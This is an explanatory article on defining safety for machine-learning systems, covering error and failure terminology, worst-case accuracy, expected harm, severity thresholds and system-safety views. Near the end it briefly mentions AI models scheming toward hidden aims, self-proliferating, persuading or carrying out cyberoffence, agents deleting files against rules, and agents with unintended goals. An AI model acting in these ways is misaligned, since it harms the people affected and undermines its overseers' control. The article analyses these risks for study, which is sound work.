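# Harmful behaviour and ordinary error in learned systems: how safety is defined

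## What do error, failure, hazard and harm mean for a system that learns?

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes largely from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Examples include photo search, cancer-screening software, chatbots and self-driving cars. All of them are sometimes wrong, and most of their wrong outputs hurt nobody. Work on their safety deals with the outputs that do hurt somebody, and with harm that follows even when every output was right. Software testers, safety engineers and machine learning researchers each brought their own vocabulary to this subject, so a word like "error" can mean different things in different documents.

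### Cognitive computing and its safety

In the 2010s part of the computer industry called such systems "cognitive computing", a term that never had an agreed definition. Gudivada, Pankanti and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Computing Systems*, describe the aim as replicating "the essence of human intelligence". Their examples include chatbots, self-driving cars and Watson, the IBM question-answering system that beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. According to them, these systems, unlike conventional software, can work with ambiguous, conflicting or missing data and give several ranked answers, each with a score. The term was broad enough to include Mycin, an early program for diagnosing infectious diseases, which was not a learned system because people wrote its if-then rules by hand.

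*Cognitive Computing Safety*, a 2017 position paper for computer architects by Zhu and Janapa Reddi, uses "cognitive computing" to mean systems built on machine learning. It defines safe cognitive computing as building these systems so that they are certain to "perform as intended without causing harmful behavior", even when the model's output is uncertain or a part fails.

That definition has two conditions, and a system can meet either one without the other. A photo app that labels a cat as a dog does not perform as intended, but nobody is hurt. A navigation app can compute exactly the route its developers intended and still send a driver through a flooded ford. Zhu and Janapa Reddi mostly treat the two conditions together because they tie safety to worst-case accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the inputs it handles worst.

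### Why a trained model still makes errors

To train a model to sort photos into cats and dogs, for example, developers start with a large set of photos that people have already labelled. The model contains millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. For each photo, it outputs a probability for each label. A formula called the loss turns these probabilities into a penalty, which is small if the correct label got a high probability and large if it got a low one. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the correct label's probability. The penalty is then about 0.01 for a probability of 0.99 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01.

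Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time, over and over, in the direction that lowers the average loss:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $x_i$ for the $i$-th of $n$ photos, $y_i$ for its correct label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ for the model's output and $\ell$ for the loss on that one photo.

Because this is an average, it can be low even when the model makes a bad mistake. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.01 on 99 photos and 4.6 on the hundredth, for an average of about 0.056. A second model gives the correct label a probability of 0.94 every time, for an average of about 0.062. The first model scores better, although it gets one photo badly wrong and the second gets none wrong. The formula also doesn't account for consequences. Unless the developers add weights, mistaking a cat for a dog adds as much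 to the loss as mistaking a pedestrian for a shadow with the same confidence.

Some error remains on any realistically difficult task, however long the model trains. Sometimes the input does not settle the answer. If 100 blurred photos look alike, and 97 show cats and three show dogs, the best possible answer is "cat" every time, which is wrong three times. The training photos are also a finite sample, and after release the model will be used with animals, cameras and lighting that the sample did not cover. Memorising the sample reduces the training loss to almost zero but can make the model worse on new photos. Finally, even the best model is probably not a perfect representation of reality, which Zhu and Janapa Reddi illustrate with a classifier that mistakes a cat for a dog.

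*Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) argues that a classifier's error does not necessarily mean there is a bug. Even with correct code and normal training, a model will misclassify some inputs, because no statistical model can guarantee 100% accuracy. In conventional software, by contrast, developers define the expected behaviour in advance, so a mismatch between expected and actual output means there is a bug.

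Zhu and Janapa Reddi instead compare these errors to permanent faults caused by design bugs. This comparison helps explain why one classic protection against hardware faults doesn't work here. That protection runs a computation on three copies of a component and takes the majority answer, which corrects a stray glitch in one copy. But if a trained model mistakes a cat for a dog, three copies of it will all make the same mistake.

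Calling errors unavoidable also raises a moral worry. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) argues that presenting harmful misclassifications as inevitable makes it harder to hold anyone to blame for them. Some errors result from a human decision, such as the assumption that the cases fall into separate categories at all. Both views seem right but incomplete. A developer cannot reduce the error rate to zero, but somebody decides what the model is for and who will rely on it.

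### Fault, error and failure

Dependable computing, the field that studies when people can justifiably trust a computer's service, has a more careful vocabulary for things going wrong. In 2004 Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, set it out as a causal chain:

- A fault is the cause, or the supposed cause, of an error. It can lie dormant until some input activates it.
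- An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure.
- A failure is an event: the service that users receive departs from correct service.

For example, the people who prepare a tumour detector's training scans might label a rare kind of tumour as healthy tissue. This mislabelling is a fault, and it stays dormant until a patient with this kind of tumour arrives. The detector then computes far too low a score for the patient's scan, which is an error, and reports the scan as clear, which is a failure of the detector.

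But the detector is only one component of a screening service. Avižienis and colleagues treat a component's failure as a fault in the larger system that contains it, so the chain starts again one level up. If a radiologist reads the same scan and spots the tumour, the chain stops, the patient gets the right diagnosis and the service does not fail. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never lead to a failure. Redundancy may catch them, as the radiologist did here, or the system may overwrite the wrong value or never use it.

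*A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) applies the same terms to AI. Its examples of failures include a service that users cannot reach and semantically incorrect text, and its examples of faults include flawed algorithms, poor model design and bad data. "Failure" here still concerns correctness, so a chatbot fails whenever it writes a false sentence, even if the sentence harms no one.

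Avižienis and colleagues grade failures by the harm they cause. In a minor failure, the harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service. In a catastrophic failure, it is orders of magnitude larger than that benefit, or too large to compare with it. They define reliability as continuity of correct service, and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. A lift that stops at the nearest floor and opens its doors whenever a sensor reading looks odd is unreliable but fairly safe, whereas one that runs perfectly for ten years and then drops is reliable but unsafe.

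They also judge failure by a system's purpose, not only by its written specification. A service can match the specification and still be unacceptable to its users, in which case the fault is in the specification.

### The different senses of "error"

Software testers use "error" for the first step in the chain. ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the syllabus of an international body that certifies testers, defines an error as a human mistake. The mistake produces a defect, for instance in code or a requirements document, and the defect may then cause a failure. For Avižienis and colleagues, a programmer's mistake leads to a fault, and the error appears only when the program runs.

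*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) reports that ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, the joint vocabulary of three standards bodies, defines an error as either an erroneous state of the system or a human action that produces an incorrect result. The vocabulary defines a fault as a manifestation of an error, so here too the error comes before the fault.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defines error and human error separately in its online vocabulary, Electropedia. Electropedia's *error* (2024) is any mismatch between what is computed, observed or measured and what is true, specified or theoretically correct. Its *human error* (2015) is any mismatch between what a person did or did not do and what the person intended or the task required. The OPC Foundation, an industrial automation body, reproduces a nearly identical definition of "error" from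 IEC 61508, the general standard on functional safety, with a note that errors do not necessarily result in a failure or a fault.

From here on, an error is an output that differs from the correct or intended one, whatever its consequences. This is close to the IEC's sense, and it is also what machine learning researchers count when they report an error rate. (For Avižienis and colleagues, such an output would be a failure of the model, and still only an error inside the larger system.)

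### Hazard, harm, severity and risk

Safety engineers start with harm and work back to its causes. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, defines harm, hazard and risk without mentioning wrong outputs. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity.

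Learned systems call for slightly different wording because they can hurt people without injuring them physically. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* includes privacy violations and manipulation among the harmful effects of model errors. "Harm" therefore means here a serious setback to a person, property or the environment, although philosophers disagree about the exact definition and about when a system has caused it. "Hazard" means a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions in its surroundings. For example, a moving car that has lost track of a pedestrian is in a hazardous state even if the pedestrian happens to step back. A safety failure is behaviour of the whole system that causes harm or creates a hazard, whether or not any output was wrong.

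ISO/IEC break the probability of harm down further into how often people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can still avoid or limit the harm. As an invented example, suppose a pedestrian crosses in front of a car on one trip in 10, the car's detector misses one such pedestrian in 10,000, and the human driver fails to brake in time in one in 10 of those cases. Multiplying the three gives one collision per million trips. A detector that misses a tenth as many pedestrians would cut the risk tenfold, and so would a driver who fails to brake in time in only one case in 100. If the same detector were used on a vehicle that runs only where no pedestrian can go, the risk to pedestrians would fall to zero with the error rate unchanged.

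Severity is usually rated on a scale. The British product safety regulator, OPSS, describes four severity categories that the European Union has used for consumer products, based on factors such as whether and how fully a person can recover from the injury. They range from effects that first aid can treat to long-term damage to health or death. The categories are for guidance only, and assessors should change them where a case calls for it.

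ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. A safe system can therefore still carry some risk. The public often takes "safe" to mean free of all risk, so ISO/IEC advise writers of standards to say "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". Because the definition also depends on a social judgement, two engineers can agree on every measurement of a system and still disagree about whether it is safe.

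The car industry has begun to bring the two vocabularies together. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), a specification for AI in cars, has a section on classifying errors by their impact on safety. It also separates malfunctions from "functional insufficiencies", where, roughly, nothing is broken but the system is not good enough for the situation on the road.

### Errors with and without harm

Whether an output was right and whether anyone came to harm are separate matters, which gives four kinds of case:

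| | No harm | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Output wrong | A phone labels a photo of a cat "dog" | A screening model reports a scan as clear, and a tumour goes untreated |
| Output right | A chatbot correctly names the capital of Australia | A navigation app correctly gives the shortest route, and a driver follows it onto a flooded road |

An accuracy score depends only on the rows, so it counts the cat and the tumour as one error each and the flooded road as a success. Safety depends on the columns, and a case can change column without any change to the model. If a pet shop's software used the "dog" label to choose a flea treatment, the cat could die, because some treatments for dogs are poisonous to cats. The columns record only what happened, so a tumour that the detector misses but a radiologist catches belongs under "no harm". The same detector is still a hazard in any clinic where nobody checks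 its reports.

Placing real cases in the table raises three questions. The first is how bad the outcome was, since outcomes range from a mislabelled photo to an untreated cancer. The second is what caused it, since the patient might have died even after a correct reading, and the driver could have turned round at the water's edge. The third is who was required to do what, such as whether the app's developer had to check for floods, the road authority to close the road, or the driver to look.

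## Is safety a matter of worst-case accuracy or of how bad the outcome is?

An accuracy score counts a mislabelled cat and a missed tumour as one error each, so a definition of safety needs another way to distinguish them. Zhu and Janapa Reddi judge a system by its accuracy on the inputs it handles worst. Kush Varshney, a machine learning researcher at IBM, proposed in 2016 to judge it by how much its errors harm people and how well anyone can predict that harm. A self-driving car that sometimes misses pedestrians would be unsafe by either standard, but the two standards can lead to different conclusions about which of two models is safer.

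### Worst-case accuracy and the safety gap

A well-trained image classifier may be right 99% of the time and still do badly on a few kinds of photo. Zhu and Janapa Reddi call this the tail accuracy problem, after a similar problem in data centres, where most requests finish quickly and a few take very long. In their example, a self-driving car works perfectly for millions of miles, and then a single life-threatening incident makes people distrust it.

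They measure the problem by what they call the safety gap. This is the distance between the worst-case accuracy that an ideal system would guarantee and the accuracy that a real one delivers. It has two parts:

- The learning gap lies between the ideal system and the best model that developers manage to train.
- The execution gap lies between that trained model and what the hardware actually runs.

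The execution gap exists partly because chip designers trade accuracy for speed and lower energy use, for example by storing a model's parameters with fewer digits. Failing memory, a defective circuit or an answer that arrives too late can widen it. Suppose an ideal detector would find every pedestrian at night, the best trained model finds 96% of them, and the compressed version on the car's own chip finds 93%. The safety gap is then seven percentage points, four from learning and three from execution.

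A majority vote among three copies works well against transient hardware faults, such as a stray particle that flips one bit in memory. If each copy independently gives a wrong answer once in 1,000 runs, at least two will be wrong in the same run about three times in a million.

The vote does not correct errors from the learning gap, because they behave like permanent design faults and recur in every copy. Another standard repair, going back to a saved state and running the computation again, produces the same wrong label.

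The calculation for the vote is correct only if the copies fail independently, which engineers often can't count on even with ordinary equipment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failure. The chance of losing all three is higher than one in a billion, because the same fire could destroy them all. Zhu and Janapa Reddi therefore suggest combining different models. Simple models that people can understand would handle the requests for which those models are clearly safe, and a complex network would handle the rest. This should help to the extent that the models make different mistakes, but models trained on the same photos may share some.

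After Air France Flight 447 crashed, investigators traced the accident to a stall caused by the mishandling of speed sensors that ice had blocked. The industry then changed how it installs such instruments and trains pilots. In 2017 Zhu and Janapa Reddi saw no comparable way to learn from a self-driving car's crash, or even to prevent the same crash from happening again.

### What the worst case leaves out

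Taken literally, worst-case accuracy can't separate good models from bad ones. On a single input a classifier is either right or wrong, so its accuracy there is 1 or 0. Its worst-case accuracy over a set of inputs $D$ is

$$A_{\text{worst}} = \min_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}[f(x) = y(x)]$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's answer, $y(x)$ is the correct one, and the bracket is worth 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. One wrong answer anywhere in $D$ brings the result down to 0. If $D$ contains every possible photo, including foggy, upside-down and deliberately misleading ones, almost any model has at least one wrong answer. An excellent model and a useless one then both score 0.

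One remedy is to restrict $D$. The operator of a campus shuttle might promise that the shuttle will detect pedestrians in daylight, on dry roads and at speeds below 20 km/h. Those conditions are the shuttle's operating domain. The promise doesn't cover snow, so someone also has to make sure the shuttle stays parked when it snows.

Another remedy is to use a percentile. Data-centre engineers often report the time within which 99% of requests finish, rather than the time of the slowest request. Testers of a classifier could similarly sort inputs into groups, for example by weather and time of day, measure the accuracy in each group, and report the accuracy of a group near the bottom. This gives them a usable number, but they have to know beforehand which groups matter, and the percentile leaves out the worst groups, where the fatal case may be.

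Even with a sensible domain and sensible groups, worst-case accuracy doesn't measure how much harm an error does. For example, one app for identifying wild mushrooms might be right 90% of the time for every species. A second might be right 99.9% of the time for deadly species but only 60% of the time for some rare edible ones, which it wrongly calls poisonous. The first app has the better worst-case accuracy, 90% against 60%. But if every error on a deadly species means calling it edible, the first app calls one deadly mushroom in 10 edible, compared with one in 1,000 for the second.

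Zhu and Janapa Reddi do give consequences some role. They ask computer architects to write "safety semantics", which would describe how the system degrades during a failure and list which safety violations are tolerable and which are not. An architect cannot draw up that list from accuracy figures alone.

### Safety as less harm and less uncertainty

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) includes the severity of outcomes in its definition of safety. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm, and therefore as a safety issue, only if its severity exceeds some threshold. Society can measure severity, for example as a level of illness, though this is sometimes difficult. Safety is then the "reduction or minimization of risk and uncertainty of harmful events". *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) applies the same definition to surgical robots, self-driving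 cars, loan decisions and advertising.

"Risk" here means the expected harm when people know how likely each outcome is. "Uncertainty" means epistemic uncertainty, in which people don't know the probabilities, or know them only in part, although more information could in principle help. The distinction comes from decision theory. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, used it to make sense of 24 principles they had collected from safety engineering. An earlier Stockholm thesis, *Safety and decision-making* (2006), argued for a concept of safety that explicitly includes epistemic uncertainty.

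Machine learning has its own quantity called risk, which is the expected loss:

$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(h(X), Y)\big]$$

Here $X$ is an input, $Y$ is its correct answer, $h$ is the model and $L$ is the loss. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all the inputs the system might receive, weighted by how often each occurs. Developers can't calculate this average because they don't know those frequencies, so they minimise the average loss on their training examples and hope that the two averages are close.

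Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that this loss is an abstract measure of the distance between two answers, not of lost life or quality of life. $L$ depends only on the model's answer and the correct one, so a spam filter's loss is the same whether it wrongly hides an advert or an urgent message from someone's boss. To reflect the consequences, the loss would also have to depend on the input, as in $L(x, h(x), y)$.

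How bad an outcome is also depends on whose point of view the developers adopt. When a bank uses a model to approve loans, every applicant wants approval, the bank wants to approve only people who will probably repay, and society wants the bank not to discriminate. Ordinary loss functions match the bank's view. Varshney and Alemzadeh encountered this problem in a project on loans for solar panels in rural India, where an applicant's surname strongly indicates religion and caste. Including the surname made the model a couple of percentage points more accurate but its decisions less fair, and they regard that unfairness as the true harm from society's perspective.

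### Why averages mislead when decisions are few

Even a loss function that weights errors correctly produces an average, which is a good guide only when it covers many cases. Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) gives the example of a region with an expected 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. With so many accidents, random variation largely averages out, and compulsory belts will save about 100 lives a year.

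Suppose someone must make a single choice between a 1-in-1,000 chance of an event that kills 50 people and a 1-in-10 chance of an event that kills one. The expected number of deaths is 0.05 for the first and 0.1 for the second. Nobody can tell in advance which choice will lead to fewer deaths, and Hansson sees no compelling reason to decide an isolated case by the expected number.

The average error rate is also less informative when a model makes few decisions. If a diagnostic model is wrong for 1% of patients on average, it will make about 10,000 errors over a million patients, give or take a couple of hundred. A clinic that uses it for only 10 patients has about a 90% chance of seeing no errors and nearly a 10% chance of seeing at least one, which would mean an error rate of 10% or more. For a model used on only a handful of patients, Varshney cares more about the maximum error than the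 average. Worst-case reasoning therefore also has a place in a definition of safety based on how bad the outcome is, but each error must be weighted by the harm it does.

### Harm that nobody has estimated

Averages cover only the risks that people can calculate. In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. According to the risk analysis, lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved, and that money could save more lives elsewhere. Hansson argues that a good engineer should install the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong. The Titanic, believed unsinkable, carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board.

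In a learned system, the calculation can go wrong because the training data differ from the conditions of use. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a model for predicting which IBM employees would resign in the next six months. Some of the features that predicted well came from contracts that obliged staff to stay for a fixed time after IBM bought their company. The pattern held in the old data but would not continue in future. The team found this problem only because they had insisted on a model made of rules that people could read.

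The data can also contain too few similar cases to support a prediction. Varshney and Alemzadeh mention an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion and resembled nobody else in the records. A model still produces a prediction for such a person, but the prediction comes from assumptions built into the method rather than from evidence. The team had a human inspect rare cases like this.

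A rare driving situation can be fatal. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a car on autopilot that failed to brake for a truck, causing the first known death in more than 130 million miles. The truck was tall and white, the sky behind it was bright, and the two vehicles were in an unusual position. Zhu and Janapa Reddi would put such a crash in the accuracy tail. Varshney and Alemzadeh add that nobody had dealt with this combination in advance because the developers had little basis for estimating how likely it was.

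### A less accurate model can be safer

Suppose people use each of two models a million times. Model A is wrong 1% of the time, and 10% of its errors are harmful. Model B is wrong 3% of the time, and 1% of its errors are harmful.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Harmful errors | 1,000 | 300 |
| Harmless errors | 9,000 | 29,700 |

Model B makes three times as many errors but causes less than a third as many harms. A screening program trained with a heavy penalty for missed tumours could behave this way, sending many healthy people for a second scan but overlooking fewer cancers. Literal worst-case accuracy doesn't help to choose between the two models, because each is wrong on at least one case and so scores 0. If the harms are all about equally bad, Model B is safer, which one can see only by looking at consequences.

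The severity of the harms could reverse this ranking. The expected harm from a model is

$$H = N \times e \times q \times s$$

where $N$ is the number of uses, $e$ the error rate, $q$ the share of errors that are harmful and $s$ the average severity of a harm. For Model A this gives $1{,}000 \times s_A$, and for Model B $300 \times s_B$. If Model B's harms are on average more than three and a third times as severe as Model A's, then Model A is safer after all.

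A short trial could also lead testers to choose the wrong model. In 1,000 uses, they would see about 10 errors from Model A and 30 from Model B, so Model A would look better. On average, only one of Model A's errors would be harmful, and in more than a third of such trials, none would be.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use similar arithmetic for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. They object that an accuracy score counts a harmless formatting error the same as the deletion of someone's files. To calculate their safety score, they multiply the probability that an agent breaks a rule, such as a ban on destructive operations, by the average severity of its violations, then subtract the result from 1. Low-severity violations count as 0.25, medium ones as 0.5 and high ones as 1.

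But multiplying probability by severity can again hide rare, severe failures. An agent that breaks a rule in 10% of tasks, always mildly, scores 0.975, and so does an agent that breaks one in 2.5% of tasks, always severely. On this scale, one severe violation counts as much as four mild ones, however large the database it destroyed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a more general objection, that expected values don't account for the common wish to take extra care to avoid large disasters. As a precaution, Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall reliability score, because good results elsewhere could otherwise mask an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

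### Who sets the threshold?

The comparison of Models A and B depends on having already sorted the errors into harmful and harmless ones. Varshney sorts them by a threshold but gives no value for it. An error is harmful if its cost, as measured by society, is "sufficiently high in some human sense". Varshney uses the same words in slides for a later talk (IBM Research, 2022).

Varshney and Alemzadeh say that society and the field of application often set the acceptable level of safety, and note that the public accepts far more deaths from motor vehicles than from commercial aircraft. The example shows how much attitudes vary about tolerable risk, which limits how often harms may happen. This limit is separate from the severity threshold, which determines which outcomes count as harms, because a death is severe enough to count both on the road and in the air.

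ISO/IEC defines safety only by a limit on risk, and *On the Meaning of AI Safety* similarly proposes defining AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Under this definition, a trivial harm can count, though it will usually be acceptable. This seems better because people then have to justify accepting a small harm rather than leave it out of the analysis.

Any such limit must vary with the setting. Participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop agreed that the same action can be a minor inconvenience in one context and a catastrophic failure in another (*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, 2025). A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of a person who needs assistance. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on AI openness and safety,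 also calls for thresholds that reflect the harms specific to each sector.

AI companies that worry about catastrophes use a much higher threshold for harm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) deals with "severe harms", meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity. This includes human extinction but excludes any harm that happens regularly, such as a self-driving car crash. The company leaves it to society to decide where the threshold lies between these extremes.

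Google DeepMind sets a high bar for severe harm because it recommends handling most risks by releasing a technology in stages, watching for problems and fixing them. That approach fails if the first incident is a disaster, so severe harms call for precautions in advance. The company's threshold separates these two ways of managing risk, whereas Varshney's separates safety from quality of service.

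A safety claim is hard to check when the threshold for severe harm is unspecified. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines the company's argument that a model is unable to scheme, or pursue hidden aims of its own. The reviewers found no formal definition of severe harm and no classification of harms by type, likelihood or detectability. The examples of severe harm were persuasion, self-proliferation and cyberoffence, which are things a model might do rather than injuries people might suffer. The reviewers would expect a safety case in medicine to specify patient outcomes and one in the car industry to use a scale of injuries.

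### Whether small harms add up

A severity threshold gives no weight to outcomes below it, however many people they affect. If an hour's delay falls below the threshold and a faulty navigation app delays a million drivers by an hour each, those delays count for nothing, even though the drivers lose about 114 years in total.

The choice between Models A and B depends on this too. Model B causes 700 fewer harms but makes 20,700 more "harmless" errors. If each of those errors is a small nuisance, and about 30 nuisances weigh as much as one harm, the two models are equally good. If nuisances weigh more than that, Model A is better overall. One can reasonably refuse to trade nuisances against injuries at any rate, but that is a moral position that has to be argued for. Some moral traditions set no lower limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Robert Nozick's remark about a tradition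 in which stealing even a penny violates someone's rights.

A small harm to each of many people is different from a small chance of severe harm to each of them. Suppose a news feed raises each user's yearly chance of severe depression by one in 100,000. With a billion users, that is 10,000 extra cases a year. Each case easily passes the severity threshold, so Varshney's definition should include it.

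Such harms would be very hard to detect, however. Hansson describes a substance that raises the rate of lung cancer among 1,000 exposed people from 10% to 10.5%. Five more people fall ill, but nobody can identify them, and the increase is too small to distinguish from chance. As a rule of thumb, studies of disease in populations reliably detect only relative increases of about 10% or more. For a common fatal disease, a cause that kills one person in 100 could therefore escape notice. Proposed thresholds for a negligible risk of death are usually far lower, at one in 100,000 or one in a million.

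### Recommendations and chatbots since 2016

In 2016 Varshney divided applications into two types. Type A includes medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing, where errors can profoundly affect people's lives. Type B includes choosing the top story on a news site, compressing streamed video and transcribing speech, where errors only lower the quality of the service. An example from Varshney's talk *When it comes to machine learning, are safety and ethics the same thing?* is a service that recommends the wrong movie.

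Varshney and Alemzadeh argued that delayed and only hypothetical harm from such "data products" is not a safety issue. For example, someone who sees an advert for a lower-paid job instead of a better one could end up with a worse life. They also argued that these products involve little uncertainty, since a company can train on billions of examples and compare versions on millions of clicks.

Neither reply is convincing as a general rule. A delay doesn't make a harm less severe, and a consequence may be "hypothetical" only because nobody has studied it. A company can learn a great deal about clicking from millions of clicks, but very little about their effects on sleep, anxiety or depression. The type of product is also a poor guide to how much harm its errors can do. If a clinic uses a speech transcription system to record doses, a misheard number can lead to a patient receiving a poisonous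 dose.

The general view of which harms count as safety problems has since broadened. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, compare recent writing on AI with traditional safety engineering, which dealt mainly with death, injury, severe psychological damage, and damage to property and the environment. They find that researchers and regulators now also count milder effects on mental wellbeing, including anxiety and compulsive use linked to recommendation algorithms. The evidence on causes is uncertain. Fearnley and Habli cite research that treats over-reliance on chatbots as both a risk factor for depression and a complication of it, so each may contribute to the other.

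Chatbots do not fit neatly into either of Varshney's types, because the same system may recommend a film to one user and answer another who is thinking about suicide. There are now lawsuits over conversations of the second kind. Developers therefore cannot treat the whole product as harmless and have to assess its uses separately.

Lowering the threshold also has drawbacks. Fearnley and Habli think the wider concept encourages developers to state exactly which harms they have considered, but they also report growing disputes within the field. They take no position on whether the change is an improvement overall. John Tasioulas, an Oxford philosopher, complained after the 2023 AI Safety Summit that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun".

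In *Risk of What?* (2025), Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues propose a definition of safety between the old one and the widest one. They would add psychological harms to safety assessments, partly because experience with social media led to new rules on them. They would leave out systemic harms, such as reinforcing social inequalities, because current safety methods can't handle them in practice. Under this definition, a feed that makes some of its users ill would be a safety matter, but showing worse-paid jobs to one group of people would remain a problem for other fields.

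## Can a system that works as specified still be unsafe?

Worst-case accuracy and expected harm are both based on a model's errors, so neither accounts for the navigation app that sends a driver onto a flooded road without making an error. Cases like this are familiar in system safety, the branch of engineering that studies accidents in aircraft, power stations and other complex equipment. Its engineers treat reliability and safety as separate properties, and some think work on AI often confuses the two.

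### Reliability and safety

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued for decades that safety and reliability are separate properties. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she calls high reliability "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety".

Leveson explains in her column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, why working as specified isn't enough to make a system safe. Someone who fires a gun in an empty desert, pointing it away from themselves, endangers nobody. The same shot in a crowded shopping mall could kill, although the gun works equally well in both places. Similarly, the inertial reference software of the Ariane 4 rocket was safe in that rocket, but when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, it led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite. Leveson concludes that software contributes to the safety of whatever it controls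 but isn't safe or unsafe by itself.

Reliability isn't necessary for safety either. A lift that stops at the nearest floor after every odd sensor reading is unreliable but safe. But stopping protects people only if the machine is harmless when stationary. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a car that brakes hard on a motorway for no reason may get hit from behind. Engineers therefore have to find a safe state for each system, and at some moments there may not be one.

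### Accidents among parts that all work

Leveson explains in a paper on software in cars that reliability engineering concentrates on accidents in which a component fails, while system safety deals with a broader class. That class includes accidents in which every component works as specified but the combination is dangerous.

Suppose one program steers a car back towards the middle of the road whenever it drifts to the edge, and another steers it towards the edge to avoid an oncoming lorry. Each passes all its tests, but the first time both act at once, their commands cancel out and the car drives straight into the lorry. Making either program more reliable wouldn't prevent the crash, because each was already doing what it was designed to do.

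Leveson instead treats safety as "a control problem rather than a reliability problem", a phrase from her book quoted in *System safety* (2018). Engineers first identify the dangerous states of the whole system, then work out which constraints would prevent them and who or what will enforce each one. A controller, whether human or computer, acts on a model of its surroundings, and according to Leveson most unsafe control actions happen because this model is wrong. For example, a pilot who doesn't realise that the aircraft has stalled will not try to recover.

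People and organisations are parts of the system too. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that employees can all do their jobs reliably and still compromise safety if those jobs serve another goal. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA gave shuttle staff screensavers that counted down to a space station launch, while its managers maintained that safety came first.

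Extra safety equipment does not always help either. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed as an additional safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan, broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac and colleagues prefer to remove hazards or make parts of the system less dependent on each other. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake before it causes an accident.

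Leveson goes further, saying that in 40 years and hundreds of software-related accidents, she has seen none in which programmers wrongly implemented requirements that were correct, complete and safe. This is hard to disprove, because one can redescribe almost any coding fault as an omission from the requirements. Coding faults can still create hazards. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, cites research on vehicle software in which a calculation returned "not a number" and the vehicle accelerated out of control.

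The division between bad requirements and bad code doesn't fit learned systems very well. A model can label a pedestrian as a bicycle even though nobody required it to and the program contains no mistake. As Khlaaf puts it, a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn.

### Whether an aligned system is a safe one

Many AI researchers describe safety as alignment, which means making a system's goals and behaviour match human values. Khlaaf objects to this in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, her 2023 paper for the security company Trail of Bits.

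Khlaaf starts from an older engineering term, the system requirement, which is a statement of what a system must do to satisfy its makers' intent or its stakeholders' needs. Intent and needs depend on human values, so alignment is one kind of system requirement. Safety engineers, however, look for harm that a system could cause when it meets its requirements as well as when it fails to meet them. Evidence that a system does what people wanted therefore doesn't establish that it is safe. Khlaaf thinks that confusing alignment with safety has allowed developers to "abdicate safety".

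Suppose a clinic wants a chatbot that answers patients' questions accurately and kindly, and gets one. A man with chest pain asks it about heartburn, then diet, then antacids. Every answer is correct and kind, but he calls an ambulance an hour too late. The chatbot did what its developers intended. In a hazard analysis before release, they would have asked what happens when someone uses it in an emergency, and they might have added a rule that it must give the emergency number whenever a user mentions chest pain.

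Developers can intend that nobody gets hurt without having worked out how people could get hurt and what would prevent it. Khlaaf says developers skip this work. One could argue that the chatbot did not meet its developers' intent, because they also intended nobody to get hurt, and that alignment therefore includes safety by definition. Even under that definition, someone would still have to identify the hazards and how to prevent them.

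She goes further and says alignment should not even count as a subset of safety. This seems too strong. An AI agent with goals its developers did not intend could hurt people, and a thorough hazard analysis would list such goals among the possible causes. Alignment would then be one safeguard among several.

### Functional insufficiency

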